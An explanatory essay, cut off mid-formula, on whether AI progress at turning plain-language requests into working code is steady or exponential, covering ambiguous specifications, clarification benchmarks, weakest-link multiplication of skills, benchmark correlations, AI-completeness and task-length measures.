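# Can Progress on Hard AI Problems Be Steady or Exponential? The Case of Turning Plain-Language Descriptions into Working Code

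## What it takes to turn a plain-language description into working code

Turning a plain-language description into working code means taking a statement, in ordinary words, of what a program must do and producing a program that does it. Computer scientists have pursued this goal since the early days of computing, for much of that time under the name "automatic programming". Language models now come closest to achieving it. They learn from very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, so they can continue a request with code meant to fulfil it. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, so it can edit files, run the program, read the error messages and try again.

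Progress on this task might be steady, with about the same gain every year, or exponential, with some measure of ability doubling at regular intervals. It might instead have to stall and jump, because the task is a composite problem, meaning that it requires several different skills in combination. A system that lacks one of these skills may accomplish little even if it has the others. It is easy to underestimate how many skills are involved until you work through a request.

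### Six words from a client

Suppose the owner of a small firm wants a program that will "email customers whose payment is late".

A program that deals with late payments needs a definition of "late". An invoice may fall due thirty days after its date, thirty days after delivery, or at the end of the following month, and the firm may allow a few days' grace. One customer has paid half, another disputes the bill, and a third sent a bank transfer yesterday that has not arrived. Deciding whether these customers are late takes knowledge of bookkeeping and of the firm's own habits, which skill with code does not provide.

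The programmer also has to account for time zones, which takes some knowledge of the world and some care with calendar arithmetic. When it is 12:30 a.m. on 1 April in Auckland, it is 4:30 a.m. on 31 March in Los Angeles. Unless the firm counts by its own local time, an invoice due on 31 March is then overdue for a customer in Auckland, while a customer in Los Angeles has more than nineteen hours left to pay.

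Handling duplicates takes data modelling and algorithm design. A customer who owes on three invoices could get three emails or one. The same person may appear in the records under two spellings. A program that runs every morning will email the same debtor every morning unless it keeps track of who has already had a reminder.

Handling failures requires systems engineering. Suppose the mail server stops after sending 200 of 500 reminders. Starting again from the top would send 200 people a second reminder, so the program should record each message it sends. But it can crash between the two steps. Recording after sending risks a duplicate, and recording before sending risks a customer getting no reminder, so somebody has to decide which error is less harmful.

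Protecting debtors' privacy requires knowledge of law and security. If the program sends a single message with every address in the "To" line, each debtor can see who the others are. Testing is a separate skill, and the programmer needs a fake mail server, a clock that she can set to 31 March, and invoices that are paid, half-paid, disputed, a day early and a day late.

Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, describe the same spread of knowledge in a bigger project, a new accounting system for a large company. A manager writes a short, vague requirement. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed one, a systems analyst translates that into programming terms, and a programmer writes the code. Accounting knowledge matters less at each step, but Rich and Waters think it very unlikely that the system will work if the programmer has none. An AI system that turns the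 manager's requirement into code has to do the work of the accounting expert, the systems analyst and the programmer.

### Plain words, formal notation and examples

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. The owner's sentence is a plain-language specification. A formal specification is written in logical or mathematical notation. For a program that finds the larger of two numbers x and y, it could require that the result m satisfy m ≥ x and m ≥ y, and that either m = x or m = y. These conditions don't describe how to find m, but a program is correct if and only if it meets them. A specification can also consist of input-output examples, such as returning 7 when given 3 and 7.

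*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) compares the three on a request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. The plain-language request can be read in two ways. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, keeping one copy of each number produces 1, 2, 3, 4, while dropping every number that occurs more than once produces 1, 3, 4.

A single example, with 1, 3, 4 as the wanted output, rules out the first reading but not a program that deletes every 2. Loaiza, Wheeler and Birdwell (2019) write in *A Partial Survey on AI Technologies Applicable to Automated Source Code Generation* that so many programs could have generated a small set of input-output pairs that finding the right one is hard even for people. Using examples this way can still work in a narrow domain, and they cite the "flash fill" function in Microsoft Excel, which infers small text-editing programs from a few filled-in cells.

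A formal version of the second reading would be that a number belongs to the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the input. This covers every possible list but is still incomplete, because it doesn't specify the order, so 4, 3, 1 would pass. Lahiri gives a worse example, a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check found this gap, and the fix was to also require every shared element to appear in the result. A formal specification can therefore be precise but wrong, and in Lahiri's view only the user can say whether it is right.

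Dijkstra (1978) makes the classic case for formal notation in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argues that formal texts obey a few simple rules that exclude a great deal of nonsense people can hardly avoid in their native languages. He expected attempts at programming in ordinary language to fail, and suspected that machines programmed this way would be as hard to use as to make. His prediction of failure has held up poorly, but a theorem by Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, partly supports his suspicion that such machines would be hard to use.

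Let H be the average information, in bits, in the exact program that a user has in mind, and let σ be the part of it that the result must get right to be acceptable. Let Δ be the overhead of describing a specialised thing in a general-purpose language, and R the redundancy of the formal language. A plain-language description then needs at least σ + Δ bits. A formal one needs H + R bits whatever σ is, because it spells out everything. Plain language can therefore be the shorter of the two only while

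σ < H + R − Δ.

A user who cares about only a few details of a program can describe it in a sentence, but one who cares about nearly every detail would do better to write the code. The theorem covers only length and leaves out the years that people spend learning a formal language, which is most of the reason for wanting to avoid one. But it does show that better models can't remove the need to get the σ bits from the user to the system somehow.

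### What the request leaves out

Marc Brockschmidt of Microsoft Research said in *Your Wish Is My CMD*, in Communications of the ACM, that no system should be expected to turn "write an operating system" into something like Windows 10 or macOS, however far research goes, because the speaker has many assumptions that the description does not capture. He also thought examples were a weak way to specify behaviour.

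Brockschmidt is right that four words do not contain enough information to specify Windows. But excellent human programmers could not produce Windows from those four words either. They would ask what the software is for and settle most of the rest by convention, since everyone expects files to have names. Brockschmidt's point is therefore a much weaker objection to a system that knows the conventions and can ask the user questions than to one that has to guess. In the same article, the computer scientist Chris Jermaine imagines a system that stops along the way to ask such questions.

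Rich and Waters had already argued that a requirement cannot be complete, with a cash machine as their example. A simple description, in which the customer inserts a card, enters a password and picks an amount, leaves out the layout of every screen, the protection of the password file against fraud inside the bank, and what should happen after each possible error in the machine, the central computer or the lines between them. They compare requirements to contracts, which work only if both sides make an effort in good faith. A programming system should likewise make reasonable assumptions about whatever the user did not mention, and not look for the easiest way to satisfy the literal wording.

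Doing what a request says is easy to confuse with doing what the requester wanted. Wagner and colleagues separate the two by distinguishing explicit constraints, which the user states, from implicit ones, which the user expects but does not state. A program does what the words say if it satisfies the explicit constraints, but it does what the requester wanted only if it also satisfies the implicit ones. A program that emails every late payer forty times a day, for example, satisfies the owner's explicit constraints but not the implicit ones.

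Some gaps in a description are harmless. If the owner doesn't care whether the reminder is in Arial or Helvetica, either will do. Wagner and colleagues distinguish this indifference from three situations in which a wrong choice is a failure. The user may have a clear intention, such as a polite email, and rely on shared knowledge to convey it. The user may trust the programmer to decide details such as how often to retry a failed message. Or the user may have a preference without knowing it yet, and discover it on seeing three separate emails go to the same customer.

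Other trouble comes from the wording itself. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, count a requirement as ambiguous only if two plausible readings of it lead to different outputs for at least one input, and they sort the cases into four types:

- Lexical: in "strings that contain a given pattern", the word "pattern" can mean a literal piece of text or a search expression with wildcards.
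- Syntactic: in "sort the list and return the unique elements in it", the word "it" can refer to the sorted list or the original one.
- Semantic: "remove duplicate occurrences" has the two readings that Lahiri discusses.
- Vagueness: "return the product of the digits" gives 180 for the number 3526, but 15 if the user meant only the odd digits.

Calling the last example "plausible" is a stretch, because hardly anyone would read "the digits" as "the odd digits". The description leaves out that information, so even a system that understands language perfectly would have to ask for it.

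*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much asking questions helps an AI agent build software from an incomplete request. It uses a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. The 100 tasks are drawn from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client, then builds the software with no further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test, and the pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

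OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions, 49% when it could question the client, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% when it could question the client. For Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, missing information caused far more failures than weak programming did, although both still failed a quarter or more of the tasks even with the full requirements.

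The 6% probably overstates the harm of not being able to ask questions. The tests depend on how the program is started and what form its output takes, so an agent that cannot ask may build something sensible that the tests cannot run. The 49% may overstate the agents' ability, because their client was another language model that had the complete requirements, and a supervising model checked each reply. Real clients don't start with a complete list of requirements. In the Upwork conversations behind the tasks, where requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69% of them came up in the first quarter of the conversation and the other 31% came up later.

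A system can also clarify an ambiguous description by asking the user questions. Lahiri describes TiCoder, which generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it can ask whether a 2 that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. The user only has to recognise the right output, without writing a specification. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%.

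Acceptance tests are a kind of automatic checker, a program that decides without human judgment whether an attempt succeeded. Checkers can be used to train systems as well as score them. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts so that behavior that led to high rewards becomes more likely. If a checker supplies the reward, nobody has to look at the attempts. But a checker covers only the requirements somebody has put into it. A test suite can check that no customer gets two reminders, but somebody must first decide that this is a requirement.

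### From automatic programming to 2017

The term "automatic programming" is a poor guide to progress because its meaning kept changing as each success became ordinary programming and no longer counted as automatic. The software engineer David Parnas, quoted by Loaiza and colleagues, called it a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. In the 1940s it referred to assemblers, which translate short codes into a machine's own instructions, and later to generating programs from languages such as Fortran.

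Research on formal program synthesis started from specifications written in logic. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a circuit from mathematical requirements, and by 1980 Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger had a method that proves a suitable output exists and extracts a program from the proof. The program is certain to meet its specification, but somebody has to write that specification. Others tried to start from ordinary language. Balzer (1975), in *Imprecise Program Specification*, wanted a system that would learn about the user's field, fill in omitted details and ask the user questions, though the user would still have to check the result. A prototype in Balzer and colleagues' *Informality in Program Specifications* (1977) used context to complete partial descriptions, and Heidorn, in *Automatic Programming Through Natural Language Dialogue*, compared four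 projects that aimed to discuss requirements with the user and then write the program. By 1992 Rich and Waters had concluded that a system could serve end users, work in any field, or run without human help, but not all three at once. Doing all three would take expertise in every field, and they saw no hint that AI was close to that.

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, ran a public tracker of AI progress, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017). It described generating programs from natural-language specifications as "a very unsolved problem", noted that such specifications are often ambiguous, and listed at least one good dataset for the task, built from trading-card games. Two years later, Loaiza and colleagues found that many approaches still worked only in the laboratory or on small problems. The tracker also distinguished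 between a problem, which is an ability to learn some important category of task; a metric, which is one way of measuring progress on the problem, usually with a test dataset; and a measurement, which is a particular system's score at a particular time. Measurements can rise quickly on a metric that covers only a small part of its problem.

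## How progress behaves when a task needs many skills at once

If even a program that emails late payers takes skills as different as bookkeeping and systems engineering, it is tempting to conclude that progress on a composite problem must stall for a long time and then jump. This weakest-link argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- A system succeeds only if it has every skill that the task needs.
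- The skills improve separately, each at its own pace.
- So success stays near zero until the last skill arrives, and then jumps.

### Multiplying the skills

Suppose a task needs five skills, and a system's chance of applying each one correctly doesn't depend on whether it gets the others right. Its chance of completing the task is then the product of the five probabilities. If each probability is 0.6, the system succeeds about 8% of the time. At 0.9 it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 95% of the time. If four of the probabilities are 0.99 and the fifth is 0.1, it succeeds 9.6% of the time, only slightly more often than when all five are 0.6.

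Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) applied the model to production where workers can make mistakes in any of several tasks, and showed that output then rises steeply with skill.

What would someone see who knew only the final score? It depends on which skills are improving.

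| Level of the improving skills | All five improve together | Four stay at 0.99, one improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 95% |

If all five skills gain 0.1 a year, the observer sees almost no success for the first few years, then yearly scores of 1%, 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. For a while the score doubles or triples every year, and she might well report exponential progress, even though each skill improved steadily.

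The right-hand column is a bigger problem for the weakest-link argument. Once four skills are nearly perfect, the final score is 0.96 times the score on the fifth, so it rises as gradually as the fifth does. The final score jumps only if the fifth skill does, so the argument must also assume that the fifth skill jumps, which doesn't follow from the task needing many skills.

Some people expect the last piece to arrive suddenly. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on a personal wiki, collects arguments that a small final addition could make an AI system far more capable, just as a machine may do nothing until its last gear is in place. On the other side, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area) examines how often technologies improve suddenly. AI Impacts had verified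 only around five cases in which a single advance matched more than ten years of earlier progress. That count leaves out measures that go from zero to something, which is the case the weakest-link argument describes. AI Impacts replies that if a new ability matters, some broader measure has usually been rising already.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a 2023 study of image generators, includes a toy model in which each skill is learned all at once. At every time step, the system has probability p of learning each of n basic abilities it still lacks, and it never forgets one. After t steps it has all of them with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p = 0.1, the chance of having a single ability passes one half at step 7. The chance of having all the abilities passes one half at step 20 for five abilities, step 26 for ten and step 33 for twenty. With many abilities, this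 chance stays low at first and then rises quickly, but going from ten abilities to twenty adds only seven steps to the time it takes to pass one half.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts smoother progress. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, scaling it up tenfold should make it about as good at combining two, and another tenfold increase should do the same for four. If developers scaled up tenfold at regular intervals, the number of skills a model could combine would double each time. Progress would then be exponential without any jump, though this is a theoretical prediction, not a measurement.

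Researchers have argued over a similar distortion in "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones seem to gain suddenly. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness comes from the scoring. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a perfect answer counts, a model that gets each digit right 60% of the time scores about 8%. With partial credit, scores rise smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the partial-credit measure used for arithmetic rewards answers that look right. By that measure, 10,234 is very close to 90,234, though the two numbers differ by 80,000.

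All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look sudden, but some jumps remain even with partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Performance still rose sharply only once a model's average error in predicting text had fallen below a threshold.

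### Easy requests and shared failures

Many programming requests don't need every skill. "Sort these invoices by date", for example, involves no privacy law or mail server. If a test has equal numbers of tasks that need one, two, three, four and five skills, a system with every skill at 0.6 passes 60%, 36%, 22%, 13% and 8% of them respectively, for an average of 28%. Testers would therefore see substantial success long before the system could handle the hardest tasks.

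A lopsided system can look even better when few tasks need its weak skill. Suppose again that four skills are at 0.99 and the fifth is at 0.1, but that every task needs the first four and only one in five also needs the fifth. The pass rate is then 79%, while the same system would pass under 10% of tasks if they all needed all five skills.

Multiplying the success rates also assumes that the skills fail independently. If five skills each succeed on 90% of tasks and all fail on the same ones, the overall success rate is 90%, not 59%. If their failures never overlap, it is 50%. Obscure or badly described tasks probably make several skills more likely to fail together, which would put the true rate above the one found by multiplying.

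Forecasters who multiply probabilities face the same problem. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reach the figure in their title by splitting the outcome into necessary steps and multiplying the probabilities. The product is sound only if each probability assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Forecasters who treat linked steps as independent can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

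### Whether skills improve separately

The premise that skills improve separately described language software quite well until about 2018. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes chains of modules that split text into sentences and words, labelled parts of speech and worked out the grammar. Engineers wrote many of these modules by hand or trained them one at a time. Then a single neural network replaced the chain, and training could adjust the whole network at once to improve the final output.

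If one model improves many skills together, its scores on different benchmarks should rise together, and they mostly do. Researchers measure this with correlations, which are 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. They also use factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could account for all the scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 across twelve tests and 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

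The pattern holds for recent models too. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component captured 79.4% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research group, found that subject matter makes only a modest difference. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones.

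Part of this agreement comes from release dates, since a 2025 model will outscore a 2019 model on almost any test. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to establish that there was a real drop. The effect of date makes it harder to tell whether two benchmarks measure different things, but it is directly relevant to the weakest-link argument, which depends on skills improving at different times. These skills improved over the same years.

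Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for why models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every skill, and developers can only improve that ability. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that are good at many things. Either world would produce much the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, weaker pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models did well on agent tasks but relatively badly on vision and advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, a skill that nobody invests in could lag for years.

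The strength of the general factor may also vary over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived. The last period contained just four models, so this is weak evidence for a split. Krakauer also found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge. Such a low correlation would matter a great deal for writing software if it held up, but it also comes from a small sample, and correlations shrink when most models score near a test's ceiling.

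Benchmarks show skills rising together, but a high correlation is compatible with one very weak skill. If models improve from 50% to 90% on one test while improving from 1% to 5% on another, the two sets of scores can correlate perfectly. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor across 156 models but also large weaknesses in some skills. One of their tests asks models to search boxes for hidden tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.989 when it also had a text description, and several models scored near zero on the harder picture version.

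There is little direct evidence on the skills that make up programming. *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026) cites a study in which five such skills (locating a fault, editing code, testing, reproducing a bug and reviewing) did not interfere with each other when trained together. Its own small trial chained separate locating, editing and testing stages on three bugs. On the hardest bug, the chain did worse than the average of its stages, possibly because misleading output from one stage threw off the next. Overall, the model did better when given the whole job at once. Three bugs are too few to settle much, but the results don't support picturing a coding model as a set of independent modules.

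### Borrowing the missing skill

A system that lacks a skill can sometimes rely on someone else for it. Suppose a person takes over the skill with the 0.1 success rate and does it correctly 95% of the time. The final score rises from under 10% to 91%, even though the machine hasn't improved. Letting agents question a client had this kind of effect in the SWE-Clar experiment.

AI Impacts argues that machines need not replace people in a single leap, because people can use machines for some skills and do the rest themselves. Drivers already used computers for navigation while doing the steering themselves, so self-driving cars brought no sudden gain in navigation. AI Impacts admits that some skills do not transfer this way. For example, a computer's fast reactions are of little use to a human driver who still has to turn the wheel.

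When people and AI share a task, the use of AI can also jump without a jump in its ability. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, show that when the quality of the result depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, a firm may do best to automate several tasks at once or none. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that it can be worthwhile to give AI a step that people do better, if the neighbouring steps are automated too. A sudden rise in the adoption of coding agents would therefore be poor evidence that the agents had suddenly improved.

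### "AI-complete" problems

In the 1980s Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete", modeled on "NP-complete" from the theory of computation, for problems that seem to need all of human intelligence. The Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, described such problems in 1991 as "just too hard". A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. By analogy, anyone who solved an AI-complete problem would have built human-level AI.

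Several researchers have tried to define AI-completeness exactly. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) propose a theory of difficulty that includes a human in the computation. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy imagines a "human oracle", a function that can do anything some human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be quickly converted into it. A problem is AI-hard, whether or not people can solve it, if a perfect solver for it would give a quick way to solve an AI-complete problem.

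Yampolskiy's first example of an AI-hard problem is writing a program from a natural-language description. The proof starts from the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. Any remark the judge makes can be turned into an assignment to write a program that answers it as an average person would, so a system that could complete every programming assignment would pass the test. Yampolskiy calls programming AI-hard rather than AI-complete because some assignments, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test, may be beyond people.

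In *AI-completeness*, McCarthy (2007) considered the notion worthwhile even though nobody had yet proved any problem AI-complete. It reflects the fact that a programming request can draw on any part of human knowledge. But it can mislead people into inferring that a system without general intelligence can make no progress on programming, because programming needs general intelligence and a system either has it or lacks it.

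Yampolskiy's proof is about a system that can complete every assignment, and it relies on a very strange kind of assignment, so it has no bearing on how hard it is to sort invoices. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is hard in the worst case, yet delivery firms plan good routes every day. Yampolskiy also noted that no program could yet do the job "outside of strictly restricted domains", which leaves room for programs that could do it inside them.

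### Machine translation

Machine translation was another standard candidate. Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, give the usual reason, that understanding arbitrary language seems to take broad general knowledge. For example, translating "The invoice did not fit in the envelope because it was too big" into German requires a feminine pronoun for "it", which refers to the invoice. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the envelope and the pronoun must be masculine. Choosing correctly takes some knowledge of paper and envelopes. A system that cannot make this choice may still translate "The invoice is due on 31 March" properly, because that sentence doesn't require such knowledge.

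Translation software could be useful while it was still far from complete. A reader who wants the gist can ignore a wrong pronoun, and a human translator can correct it. Language models can now translate, among many other things, but people had already been using worse systems for years.

Scoring helped make this progress visible. Eckersley and Nasser explain that human judgment is the real test of a translation but is expensive and hard to repeat, so researchers also use automatic scores such as BLEU, which compares a system's output with professional translations. A translated sentence with one wrong word still gets most of the credit, whereas one wrong character can stop a program from running. Some of the contrast between gradual progress in translation and sudden progress in code may therefore come from how people score them. Progress in translating contracts, for example, would look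 more sudden if a single wrong clause made the whole translation count as a failure.

### When the last part is the hard part

Partial credit can also mislead. A translation system that guessed every ambiguous pronoun would get about half of them right and lose very little on BLEU, without learning anything about the objects the pronouns refer to. Self-driving cars are another example. Leech and colleagues, reviewing work up to January 2023, found that the cars were still only borderline practical after ten years of tests on public roads. They drove well in most situations, but the remaining ones were still difficult.

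Suppose a system needs five skills, developed one after another. The first four take a year each and the fifth takes twenty. After four years, the system has four of the skills, but only a sixth of the necessary time has passed. If four in five tasks don't need the missing skill, its pass rate could be near 80%. Someone who extended a straight line through those four years would expect the work to finish in year five, but it would take until year 24.

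Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy, where weak links hold back the gains from AI. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, expects AI's abilities to stay extremely uneven. Both views imply that impressive results on some tasks are a poor guide to how long others will take, though neither rules out progress before AI acquires the last skill a task needs.

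Developers' incentives push the other way, because they gain most by improving the weakest skill. With four skills at 0.99 and one at 0.1, raising the weak skill to 0.2 doubles the final score, while perfecting one of the strong skills raises it by only about 1%. AI Impacts argues more generally that people spend more to cross a threshold when crossing it would bring a large reward, which tends to even out the gains relative to the cost. But effort helps only if developers can tell whether the skill is improving, and they have no ready-made way to check whether a system has understood what the owner of a small firm means by "late".

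## What steady and exponential mean for a skill without a natural unit

Skill at turning requests into programs has no natural unit, unlike weight, which can be measured in kilograms. People measure a proxy instead, such as the share of test tasks a system solves or the length of the jobs it can finish, and describe how that number grows. The same improvement can be steady on one measure and exponential on another.

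### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period, as in 10, 20, 30, 40. It grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor each period, as in 10, 20, 40, 80, so its doubling time is constant. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is faster than exponential. A quantity that took four years to double, then two, then one, and so on, would pass every finite level within eight years. S-shaped growth begins almost exponentially, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

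The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. An S-curve that starts at 1, doubles every year at first and has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 31 after five years, while an exponential with the same start and initial growth rate reaches 32. After ten years, they reach 506 and 1,024. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to the task lengths that METR, a research organisation, has measured for AI agents, but concedes that the data alone cannot rule out either shape. Its case for a ceiling rests on the hypothesis that gains from larger models and more data had levelled off, and that better reasoning kept overall ability growing for a while longer.

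A pass rate can't grow exponentially for long. If it starts at 5% and doubles every year, it reaches 80% after four years and would have to reach 160% in the fifth. But the odds of success (successes per failure) have no ceiling. At a 5% pass rate, the odds are 1 to 19. If they double every year, the pass rate goes 5%, 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63%, 77%, 87%. The same progress is then an S-curve when measured by pass rate, exponential when measured by odds, and linear when measured by the logarithm of the odds.

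### Ranks, differences and ratios

Some scales only rank systems. If judges rank three programs first, second and third, the gap between first and second may be tiny or huge, so it makes no sense to ask whether progress on such a scale is linear or exponential. On other scales, differences are meaningful but ratios aren't. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same change as going from 20 °C to 30 °C, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the zero is arbitrary. Meaningful differences are enough to call growth linear, but calling it exponential also requires meaningful ratios, which minutes and money have.

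Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) that researchers often choose an AI metric because it ranks systems correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps between scores to mean anything. A pass rate is a borderline case, because the size of a gap depends on which tasks are in the test. A system at 40% solves twice as many tasks as one at 20%, but if the testers replaced half the tasks with easier ones, the same systems might score 65% and 55%.

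The Elo rating, which began in chess, is a scale on which differences have an exact meaning. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change these predictions, so a player rated 2,800 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1,400.

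Elo is the logarithm of another measure, called Bradley–Terry strength, which Fogelson and colleagues explain as a number of lottery tickets. Each player holds some tickets, and a single draw decides who wins. A player with ten tickets beats a player with one ticket ten times out of eleven. If a system starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly while its number of tickets grows exponentially, by 78% a year. Its expected score against that opponent starts at 50%, rises to 64%, 76%, 85%, 91%, 95% and 97% over the next six years, and levels off.

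### From step errors to task length

Task length does have a true zero, and a simple model connects it to error rates. Suppose a job has n steps, each step fails with probability e, the failures are independent, and a single failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is (1 − e)^n. Setting this to one half gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69 / e,

because ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a step error of 1%, a system has an even chance on a job of about 69 steps. With 0.5% it can manage 138 steps, and with 0.1% it can manage 693.

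Now let the step error halve every year.

| Step error | Task length at 50% success | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 138 steps | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 277 steps | 78% | 8% |
| 0.125% | 554 steps | 88% | 29% |
| 0.0625% | 1,109 steps | 94% | 54% |

The task length doubles every year, which is exponential growth. But someone who watched only the 100-step task would see gains of 24, 17, 10 and 6 percentage points and conclude that progress was running out. Results on the 1,000-step task alone would show almost no gain for two years and then a surge.

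Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. They also had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a word list, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps in one go with at least 80% accuracy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, those lengths would imply accuracies per step of about 99.99% and 99.81%. In a test of 1,000 separate steps, the two models would differ by about two errors.

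Fogelson and colleagues build on this model to explain why task length might grow exponentially over time. An AI model's error rate tends to fall as a power of the compute used to train it, so if developers increase that compute exponentially, the error rate falls exponentially and task length rises exponentially. This mechanism is plausible but probably too weak to explain the growth alone. They estimate that halving the error rate, which doubles task length, takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. METR had measured a doubling of task length about every seven months, and matching that pace would require training compute to grow more than 2,000-fold every year. No developer has come near that, even if better algorithms count as extra compute, so other advances, such as training models to reason, must have contributed substantially.

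Their main theorem concerns the gap between developers whose spending on computing grows exponentially and developers on a fixed budget, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On a bounded measure (one with a ceiling), the gap always shrinks to zero eventually. On an unbounded measure, it can last or widen. Suppose one developer stays two rows ahead of another in the table. At first the leader is 41 points ahead on the 100-step task and 208 steps ahead in task length. Two years later, the lead has shrunk to 16 points but grown to 832 steps, so whether the rival seems to be catching up depends on the measure.

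### Whether steps fail independently

Ord (2025) applied the same model to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute, its success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and one in sixteen four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate because the agent has to get through both halves without failing.

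The model also gives the task length at other success rates. An agent with a 50% length of ten hours would have an 80% length of about three hours and a 99% length of under nine minutes. METR's figures fit this only roughly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% lengths four to six times shorter than 50% lengths, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. But the two lengths grew at almost the same pace, with the 50% length doubling every 207 days and the 80% length every 204.

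Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts a new analysis based on a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−(t/T)^k),

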